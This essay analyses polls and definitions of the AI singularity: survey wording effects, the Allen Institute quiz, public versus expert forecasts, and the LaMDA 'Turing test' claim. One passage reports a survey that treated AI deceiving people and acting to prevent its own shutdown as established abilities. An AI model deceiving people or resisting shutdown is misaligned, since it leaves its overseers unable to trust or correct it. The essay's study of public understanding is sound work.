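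However, the poll is more than three years old, and awareness has probably risen since. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 81% had heard at least some about the singularity, compared with 28% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. That second group made up two-thirds of adults in April 2023. Many more people use AI now, but the early users were presumably already more interested in the subject, so awareness may not have risen as fast as use.

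### What people think it means

Morning Consult gave respondents a definition of "singularity," so its survey doesn't show what they thought the word meant. Without people's own definitions, the claim that the public has the wrong definition rests on indirect evidence, mostly from questions about human-level AI and superintelligence.

Some survey evidence suggests public confusion about AI. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports a survey that asked Americans when three kinds of AI would arrive, without defining the terms. The median forecasts were two years for "artificial general intelligence", five for "human-level artificial intelligence" and five for "artificial superintelligence". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives the sample as 1,099 adults, surveyed between May and July 2023.

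Researchers often use the first two terms for the same thing, so the three-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that many respondents took "general" to mean something less than human-level. Respondents gave identical forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence, perhaps because they didn't distinguish between the two, or because they expected the first to lead to the second almost at once, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

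Forecasters, like the general public, can give inconsistent dates. In December 2023, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032, but their answers to other questions implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years earlier. The questions defined the milestones differently, and nobody had reconciled them.

People may also expect human-level AI to have feelings. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on nationally representative polls by the research company Public First. More than 40% of Americans said an AI would have to be capable of emotions to be as smart as a human, and only slightly more said it would have to be conscious. This resembles the mistake David Wood complained about, of thinking that the singularity is when an AI becomes self-aware. But "smart" is an everyday word, and someone might reasonably think a machine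 without feelings would be bad at understanding people.

Survey results differ when pollsters explain the terms first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults, interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

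Most respondents expected both human-level AI and Superhuman AI, but they expected Superhuman AI much later, and few thought the first would quickly lead to the second, despite being told in the description that many AI researchers thought the transition could take months or even weeks. So when Americans know what the terms mean, they can tell human-level AI from superintelligence, and most doubt that a fast intelligence explosion will lead from one to the other. Many specialists share this doubt, though it may be wrong.

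### The quiz that 84% failed

People often cite a quiz by the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, as a sign of public ignorance. DeCario (2023) reports in *America needs AI literacy now* that only 16% of 1,547 American adults passed it. The quiz had 20 statements, which respondents marked "true", "false" or "don't know".

GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* reports on a survey conducted online from 13 to 15 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The sample matched census figures for gender, age, race, education and region.

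Most people knew some of the basics, such as that smart speakers use AI (78%) and that AI learns from large amounts of data (73%). But according to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, only about half knew that AI could beat the best chess players, although Deep Blue had done so nearly 25 years earlier. Respondents split almost evenly between "true", "false" and "don't know" on whether AI can think for itself.

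The pass rate is less informative than it looks because people could pass by guessing. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, 12 correct answers out of 20 were enough to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would have about a 25% chance of passing, which is higher than the actual pass rate. DeCario describes the pass mark as above 60%, which would require 13 correct answers and reduce that chance to 13%.

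Most respondents weren't guessing at random, and they could also answer "don't know", which never earned a point. Suppose two people each know ten of the answers. One answers "don't know" to the rest and fails with a score of ten. The other guesses the rest and has about a 99% chance of scoring the 12 needed to pass. The pass rate therefore depends on people's willingness to guess as well as their knowledge.

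The quiz's answers are also out of date. It marked people wrong for believing that AI could write basic software by itself (79% did) or that a single AI program could do a broad range of tasks (70% did). DeCario explained that AI programs are "savants" that can perform only narrow tasks after extensive training. Today AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and a single model can write essays, software and mathematical proofs.

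The quiz asked about the AI of 2021, and most of the 79% were probably overestimating it. But anyone who cites the 16% figure today is relying partly on answers that would now be wrong. Even at the time, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wasn't sure of some of the answers. One statement was about whether AI could analyse chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. Ng had contributed to research in which a system did about as well as people, but he leaned towards "don't know" because such systems often did worse outside the laboratory.

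The same thing happened to a question in Public First's 2024 polling. Many respondents thought that AI models were good at mathematics and bad at sounding empathetic, which Dupont and colleagues called almost the opposite of the truth. Just over two years later, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the respondents' belief about mathematics had become true, though they were still wrong about empathy. They seem to have assumed that AI models were like ordinary computers, which was a poor reason to think the models were good at mathematics.

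### Knowledge and confidence

Newer quizzes make the public look better informed. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* found that many Americans could recognise common uses of AI in daily life, although fewer could identify all six in its quiz. But recognising that a product uses AI is fairly easy and has little to do with the singularity.

Bryson Gillette's survey is more relevant, because it asked what AI could already do and when it might be able to do the rest. Respondents answered 16 of these questions:

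| Correct answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 12–16 | 24% |
| 8–11 | 61% |
| 0–7 | 15% |

Many people knew that AI could translate correctly and recommend films, and that it couldn't run a successful company. Fewer knew about its more worrying abilities. Just under half knew that AI could deceive people, and even fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

A campaign group has an interest in these last two results, and some of the answers are debatable. For example, the pollsters counted as correct the claim that AI can't experience genuine emotions, which most researchers believe but nobody can prove. Still, many respondents underestimated AI, so the results don't suggest that the public believes anything it sees in films.

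The survey also suggests that people's own ratings of their AI knowledge are unreliable. Of those with the highest scores, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge had views similar to those of the lowest scorers. For instance, 36% of the self-described experts expected something to prevent the development of Superhuman AI, compared with 31% of the lowest scorers and only 15% of the highest.

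Someone who shares an opinion with low scorers may still know a lot, and people who work in AI may have their own reasons for holding these views. But polls that rely on self-assessment probably measure confidence as much as knowledge. For example, Public First found that 32% of Americans felt able to explain how modern AI models work, though Dupont and colleagues point out that even leading experts don't fully understand this.

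Public First also asked how confident people were that they could tell whether they were chatting with an AI. In the May 2024 report, 43% were not confident they could tell in under a minute, and nearly a third were not confident they could tell in under ten minutes. Most people over 55 were not confident they could tell in under ten minutes.

People who expected to spot an ordinary chatbot in 2024 were probably right. Judges in Turing tests usually identified GPT-4o, which came out the same month as the poll report, when it had no persona prompt. GPT-4.5's success in Turing tests came later.

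### How the wording changes the answer

Survey results on AI sentience can depend heavily on the question. Anthis and colleagues found that one in five American adults in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares this result with a Public First poll from the same year, in which only 5% believed it. Also in 2023, Morning Consult asked whether existing tools were "capable of" sentience. About two-thirds of weekly AI users said yes, compared with just over a third of people who had never used an AI tool.

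These numbers differ widely, though they seem to measure the same belief. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but the Morning Consult question is also ambiguous. A tool "capable of" sentience might already be sentient or might only be able to become so.

The same ambiguity affects Morning Consult's most striking result, that 61% of adults believed existing AI tools were capable of "achieving AI singularity" (16% "definitely" and 45% "probably"). Only 41% had heard at least some about the singularity, so at least a fifth of all adults gave one of these answers despite having heard little or nothing about it.

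The question had no "don't know" option. Before answering, respondents were also told that technology companies had reported signs of AGI and that Elon Musk and others wanted a pause. Many were probably reacting to this introduction instead of reporting a belief they already had. The result is poor evidence that most Americans thought the singularity was close in 2023.

Even the format of an answer can change survey results. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), the institute once asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Few people can have had a firm opinion that fits both answers.

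Changing a question's wording doesn't always change the answers. In GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe report an experiment in which some Americans answered a question about managing "AI", others about "robots", and others about both. The choice of term made no difference to their answers. But pollsters can't know whether wording matters without testing it, and most polls use only one version of each question.

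### Who answers

Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports a September 2025 poll that asked readers whether AI should be allowed to reach the singularity. Of 1,787 respondents, 46% wanted AI development to stop now and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. Only 5% said it didn't matter because AI would never reach the singularity.

These votes are very weak evidence about the public. They came from people who read a science website, opened an article on the subject, and were interested enough to vote. More votes wouldn't help, because they would come from the same kinds of people. The article also gave readers a frightening definition of the singularity, as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes a superintelligence that can improve itself and escape human control.

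Pew recruits its survey panel by choosing home addresses at random, so nearly every American adult has some chance of taking part. Many other pollsters use volunteers from online panels and then weight the answers to match the population's age, sex, education and other traits. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but it can't fully correct for having too many people who like talking about technology unless the pollster knows how common they are in the population.

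The more basic gap is geographical, since the research reviewed in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from North America and Europe. Dreksler, Law and colleagues found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and they warn against applying Western findings elsewhere. They also note a lack of good surveys that repeat the same questions over time. This is a serious problem because people polled in 2021 were judging a very different technology.

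### The public's forecasts and the researchers'

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

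AI researchers had answered a similar question in 2016. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the researchers' method, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. In a separate study by Toby Walsh, experts also gave a later median date (2061) than readers of a news article about AI (2039).

At the time, this looked like a clear case of public misunderstanding. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, because the researchers' definition required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain such a large difference. They say a 2017 pilot using the researchers' definition produced similar results, but the definition they quote from the pilot requires only average human performance. The pilot therefore doesn't show how the public would have answered under the stricter definition.

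The public gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2026. It is now the end of that year, and such intelligence doesn't exist in Zhang and Dafoe's sense, if only because so much paid work is physical and machines still can't clean or build a house as well as an ordinary person. That doesn't refute a forecast of even odds. If such machines arrive before the middle of 2043, the midpoint between 2026 and the AI researchers' date of 2061, the public's date will have been closer.

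The researchers' forecasts have since moved much closer to the public's. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 14 years earlier than they had estimated in 2016.

More recent expert forecasts are still fairly cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median forecast for the date was 2050. The survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, but the AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every such occupation, at no more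 than five times the cost.

If that date is right, the researchers of 2016 may have been closer than the public after all. But LEAP's experts have recently underestimated AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one the following year. In spring 2026, they expected the best AI to complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability by December. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still running.

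Two cases are a reason to expect a date earlier than 2050, though they don't show that the experts are wrong. The public's 2018 forecast now looks closer than the researchers' for intellectual work. But Zhang and Dafoe asked about all economically relevant tasks, and which forecast is closer for those depends on robots and is still an open question.

Being closer doesn't mean the public understood AI better. Many people answer near 50% when they have no idea, and the median 10-year forecasts were 54% in the main survey and 44% in the pilot. People also don't seem to have held these expectations very firmly. In Public First's 2024 polling, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority said the same. If most people had really expected machines to overtake them at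 nearly everything by about 2026, they should have found AI's development slower than they had expected.

### When the public became the cautious ones

In LEAP, the public expects less progress from AI than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' median forecasts from the first three surveys, in 2025, and found that the public predicted less progress in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For example, 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030.

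The table gives the years by which each group thought the milestone at least as likely as not.

| Survey of the public | Milestone | Public | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 | 2061 (2016 survey, stricter definition) |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | "Human-level artificial intelligence", with no definition | 2028 | 2047 (2023 survey, machines better at every task) |
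| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | 2037 | 2030 |

One possible explanation is that the public has changed its mind since ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar. But the questions also differ, since the first two milestones are broad and the third is narrow and measurable. LEAP also gives people background information and past figures for each question, and ties their pay to accuracy. The typical member of the public spends 29 minutes on each survey. Seeing past figures may lead people to assume that the future will be much like the past.

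This can't be the whole explanation, since the experts see the same information and still expect faster progress. Most of LEAP's 1,400 or so members of the public had also been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may think more carefully about forecasts than most people do, even though the institute weights their answers to match the population.

People still give bold answers to broad questions. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, most of whom expected AI to surpass human abilities. Someone can consistently believe this and expect AI to need another decade to handle a full day's programming reliably. On that narrower question, the public now looks too pessimistic about AI's progress. In May 2026 the best model was already reliable on tasks of about three hours,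 twice as long as the best model could manage when the survey opened three weeks earlier.

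## Whether the popular definition is a mistake

People who look up the singularity usually read that it involves AI surpassing human intelligence. Whether this misleads them depends on what else they read and what they then expect.

### What people read

Built In, a technology industry website, calls the singularity a future event "at which computer intelligence surpasses that of humans". In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes AI surpassing humans as a "threshold" known as the singularity. An older article, TechRadar's *When will Singularity happen*, adds that computers must be able to store human intelligence digitally.

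Other definitions are fuller. Mucci's IBM explainer, *What is the technological singularity?* (2024), describes runaway technological growth in which AI surpasses people, improves itself and changes civilisation unpredictably. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, insanlığın teknolojik tekillik döneminin eşiğinde olduğunu söyledi* (December 2026) covers much the same ideas in one sentence. Sanders (2026) writes in Newsweek's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that AI would advance so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension". EBSCO begins with technology that overwhelms human civilisation, then lists several versions of the idea.

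In the table, "later" means the writer brings up the idea outside the definition, and a dash means only that the definition leaves the idea out.

| Source | AI surpasses people | AI improves itself | People can't predict or understand it | AI becomes self-aware | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built In | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Later |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Yes | – | Later | – | – |
| TechRadar | Yes | Later | – | – | Later |
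| Mucci | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Later |
| Anadolu Ajansı | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Sanders | Later | Later | Yes | – | – |
| EBSCO | In one version | In one version | Yes | In one version | Later |

Six of the seven examples mention self-improvement somewhere, and six mention a loss of human foresight or understanding. Seven examples are too few to show what the press prints in general, but people who read past the first sentence of these would learn more than the popular definition.

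None of the seven makes the Turing test part of the definition. Four mention it later, for different reasons. Mucci credits Turing's 1950 paper with laying a foundation for today's discussion of the singularity. Built In treats the progress of AI as a sign of how close the singularity is, and uses Turing tests to measure that progress. TechRadar warns readers not to confuse AI with the singularity, and quotes the computer scientist Kevin Curran, who points out that behaving like a human and behaving intelligently aren't quite the same. People who think passing the test is the singularity may have merged two ideas that often appear in the same article.

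Some of these articles also contain plain errors. Mucci paraphrases Vinge as describing a point beyond which human affairs, as currently understood, "could continue", which drops the word "not" and reverses the meaning. TechRadar says Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to be "infinitely more powerful" than all human intelligence by 2045, but his own figure was a billion times more powerful. The articles also disagree on which machine, if any, has passed the Turing test. TechRadar says none has, while Built In names Eugene Goostman in 2014 and EBSCO names Google's AI in 2022.

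### How Google's AI "passed" in 2022

EBSCO supplies research databases to libraries, so students may well rely on its entry. One mistake in the entry is the claim that John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in 1958. He died in February 1957. As Built In explains, 1958 is the date of Ulam's tribute to him, which recalled an earlier conversation between the two men. The error is harmless because it doesn't affect how people think about the future.

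The statement about Google is more serious. EBSCO gives Kurzweil's forecast that AI will pass a valid Turing test in 2029, then adds, "However, Google's AI passed the Turing test in 2022." A reader would naturally conclude that the milestone arrived seven years early. The claim matches a Washington Post article listed in the entry's bibliography, written by Will Oremus and dated 17 June 2022. The article's headline says that Google's AI passed a famous test and "showed how the test is broken", but EBSCO repeats only the first part.

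The AI was LaMDA, a conversational system. That month Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Post that it had shown signs of sentience, and Google suspended him. InDaily Queensland's *I'm not a robot* (2022) reported that he also claimed LaMDA could easily pass the Turing test. TechRadar's *Google AI shares our wants and needs* (2022) rejected the idea that LaMDA was sentient but said it was "clearly passing the Turing test". The writer relied on Google's public demonstration and the material Lemoine released.

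That material wasn't a Turing test. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator talked to LaMDA over several sessions and edited the results into one conversation. LaMDA began by introducing itself as an "automatic language model", and Lemoine replied that he and his collaborator were engineers at Google. Both questioners knew they were talking to a machine, so they had nothing to guess and no human witness to compare it with. By EBSCO's own rule, a computer passes if it fools a human questioner at least half the time, but none of these accounts reports how often LaMDA did so.

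In Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), Lemoine explains that a proper Turing test first measures how well people can imitate one another, then replaces one of them with a machine and changes nothing else. The host, Robert Marks, says Lemoine had proposed running a Turing test at Google. Lemoine still says that LaMDA can pass "fairly clearly", and Marks agrees that it probably has, although he is on a waiting list to try it. Marks thinks the older model GPT-3 probably passes too, but Lemoine answers "absolutely not", because GPT-3 contradicts itself and gets stuck in loops. They have no test results for either model, so both are relying on their impressions.

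In the University of Southampton's *LaMDA & LeMoine*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that LaMDA doesn't pass the Turing test because the test was never really about fooling people. On that strict reading, the language models that have since been credited with passing presumably don't count either. On the usual reading, LaMDA might have done quite well, but nobody can tell from a conversation with its own engineers. Lemoine claimed that LaMDA could pass, TechRadar reported that it was passing, and by 2024 EBSCO was listing Google's AI as having passed. Jones and Bergen's much better evidence of a language model passing came three years after LaMDA's supposed pass, and it was for five-minute games.

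### What films and news add

Techdirt's *Google AI Fracas Shows How The Modern Ad-Based Press Tends To Devalue* blames advertising for the way the LaMDA story spread, because a story about a talking machine that might be sentient attracts more readers than one explaining why it isn't. Several outlets published corrections after a few days, but Techdirt thinks the corrections probably got a fraction of the attention, and predicts that people at parties will be repeating the story for years. This is plausible, but Techdirt offers it as a guess, not a measurement.

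Films may matter more, because they show what a machine takeover might look like. In *Terminator 2*, the military computer Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 and soon starts a nuclear war. This is an especially clear example of the singularity as a single visible moment caused by a conscious machine.

But a famous film doesn't necessarily persuade its audience. UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views of AI technology* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,900 American adults in March 2020. Among people who often watched science fiction, 67% wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. If films like *Terminator 2* made their audiences hostile to AI, frequent viewers should have been less favorable to it.

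The survey doesn't show that science fiction makes people like AI, since people who already like technology may watch more science fiction. It also measured support for AI, not what people expected AI to be like. A viewer could support AI and still think it will one day become self-aware, as Skynet did.

Daniel Dennett thought popular ideas about AI had gone wrong in a similar way. He believed the public had lost sight of the old distinction between engineering and simulating human thought: "to lay people AI means passing the Turing Test, being humanoid." He expected people to keep imagining that any machine with an impressive new ability must be an agent much like a human.

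Dennett was talking about AI, though people often cite remarks like this as if they were about the singularity. He gave no survey evidence, and later polls support him only partly. The many Americans who think a truly smart AI would need emotions seem to have a humanoid in mind, but those who expected AI models to be better at mathematics than at empathy were picturing something more like a calculator.

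### The case against the popular definition

Critics can fairly complain that the popular definition turns a long process into a single threshold. Machines overtook people at arithmetic and chess long ago, and at many kinds of mathematical problem in 2026, but they still do worse than professionals on most freelance projects. There may never be one date on which AI surpasses human intelligence.

Headlines tend to assume that the singularity has an agreed threshold. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported Altman's statement that we were in the singularity. On a podcast released on 6 December, according to Sanders, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Someone who saw only the two headlines would reasonably think that one of them was wrong, because a threshold crossed in July can't still be ahead in December. Altman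 probably had no exact threshold in mind on either occasion, and Sanders says that there is no agreed one.

The definition also leaves out the cause of the change. Suppose two people agree that AI will surpass human intelligence. One expects it to end up slightly ahead of the best professionals and stay there, while the other expects each generation of AI to build a much better one within months. Both forecasts fit the popular definition, but they differ on almost everything that would matter to a government or a school-leaver. However, this objection applies only to the one-sentence version, and most of the articles in the table go on to mention self-improvement.

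The Turing test is the weakest part of the popular definition. If passing the test brought the singularity closer, Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy, should have done so in 2014. In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, Kahn (2022) reports Gary Marcus's observation that ELIZA and Goostman both convinced some people and neither led to AGI. In *Nonsense on Stilts*, Marcus calls the test an "overrated" benchmark and says Goostman was good enough to fool "a few foolish judges for a few minutes".

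### The case for it

People who know the subject well often talk about the singularity as the press does. Dennett, who compares the singularity to an urban legend, introduces it as the "fateful moment" when AI becomes more intelligent than its makers and seizes power. Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which defines the singularity as accelerating change that transforms what it means to be human. But he subtitles the new post "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away," using "superhuman AI" as shorthand for the singularity.

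Altman and Kurzweil have also encouraged the popular definition. In December, Altman said it is hard to foresee what AI will do "as the models get much smarter than people", which combines the popular definition with something like Vinge's limit on prediction. Kurzweil, as AI Myths quotes him, treats a valid pass of the Turing test as achieving human-level intelligence. He puts the singularity sixteen years after that, and a reader who remembers the test but forgets the gap will make an understandable mistake.

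Specialists also haven't agreed on a definition, so it is hard to say that the public is using the wrong one. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, and Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that writers mixed up three schools of thought. If Good's intelligence explosion were the only correct meaning, Kurzweil would also be misusing the word, which appears in the title of his book.

That defence covers only part of the popular definition. Some specialists define the singularity by superhuman intelligence, or come close to it, so a member of the public who does the same roughly agrees with them. But none of the main accounts defines it by a Turing test, so the specialists' disagreement doesn't support that part of the definition.

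A more general defence is that words mean what people use them to mean. A "quantum leap" in physics is tiny, but newspapers use the phrase for a large change and readers understand it. Futurists can't easily object to this kind of change, since they took "singularity" from mathematicians and mostly dropped the requirement that something become infinite. If enough people now use the word for AI surpassing human intelligence, a good dictionary should include that meaning.

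This seems right about the word, but changing a word's meaning doesn't change what will happen. Problems start when someone accepts a claim in one sense and draws conclusions from it in another. For example:

1. Altman says that we are in the singularity.
2. The singularity is the point at which AI escapes human control.
3. So AI has escaped human control.

Each of the first two statements reasonably reports how somebody uses the word. The conclusion doesn't follow, because Altman's version of the singularity can begin while people are still in charge. Either definition would have been fine if the reader had used it throughout.

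### Mistakes that change what people expect

Much of what critics complain about is ordinary shorthand. A journalist who writes "when AI surpasses human intelligence" in an article about share prices hasn't misled readers much, and a longer definition would probably lose their attention. A mistake is worth correcting when it would lead people to watch for the wrong thing or prepare at the wrong time.

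Expecting one unmistakable moment is a mistake of this kind. Quiroz-Gutierrez concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was more a sign of how hard the singularity may be to recognise than proof that it had arrived. The most relevant changes so far have been gradual. OpenAI's agents came to finish far more research tasks unaided during 2026, but an outsider would not have noticed a change on any particular day. Someone waiting for an obvious turning point could conclude that nothing important had happened yet.

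A sudden break, such as Vinge's hard takeoff, is still possible, so people who expect a dramatic moment could be right. But Vinge thought it might come without warning, and in that case anyone who had waited for a sign would have no time left to prepare.

The timing matters for policy too. According to Sanders, Altman now thinks governments will need to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He isn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well. Such a limit has to be in place before AI passes it, so people who plan to act once the singularity has visibly arrived would support it too late.

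Expecting a conscious machine can also mislead people about how far off the singularity is, because whether an AI can design a better AI doesn't depend on whether it has feelings. EBSCO includes a computer that "becomes self-aware" among its versions of the singularity and adds that no such AI existed as of 2024, which a reader could take as evidence that the singularity must be far off. But if we had good evidence that today's models are unconscious, we would learn very little from it about what they will be able to do.

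Experts have also confused sentience with intelligence. In Kahn's account of the LaMDA affair, nearly all the researchers who commented agreed that the system wasn't sentient. One of them, David Pfau of DeepMind, went further and predicted that people would one day be amazed that anyone had thought language models were *intelligent*, as they are now amazed that people once thought cameras stole souls. Four years later, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics. Pfau may well have been right about sentience, but his comparison now looks wrong about ability.

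Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, called the affair a "wake-up call" about how readily some people conflate creativity, intelligence and consciousness. He didn't think OpenAI's communications had contributed. The linguist Emily Bender replied sarcastically, implying that OpenAI's claims to be making progress towards AGI by building ever bigger language models had affected what people believed about chatbots. She had a point, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had suggested on Twitter that February that large models might be "slightly conscious".

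The opposite mistake, seeing a humanlike mind in any machine that talks well, causes practical problems even if no singularity ever comes. Dennett worried less about machines that outthink people than about "basically clueless" ones that people trust with decisions far beyond the machines' competence. Today's models are much more capable than the ones he had in mind, but their abilities are still very uneven. A person who assumes that a fluent chatbot has the rest of a human's abilities will have trouble predicting where it will fail.
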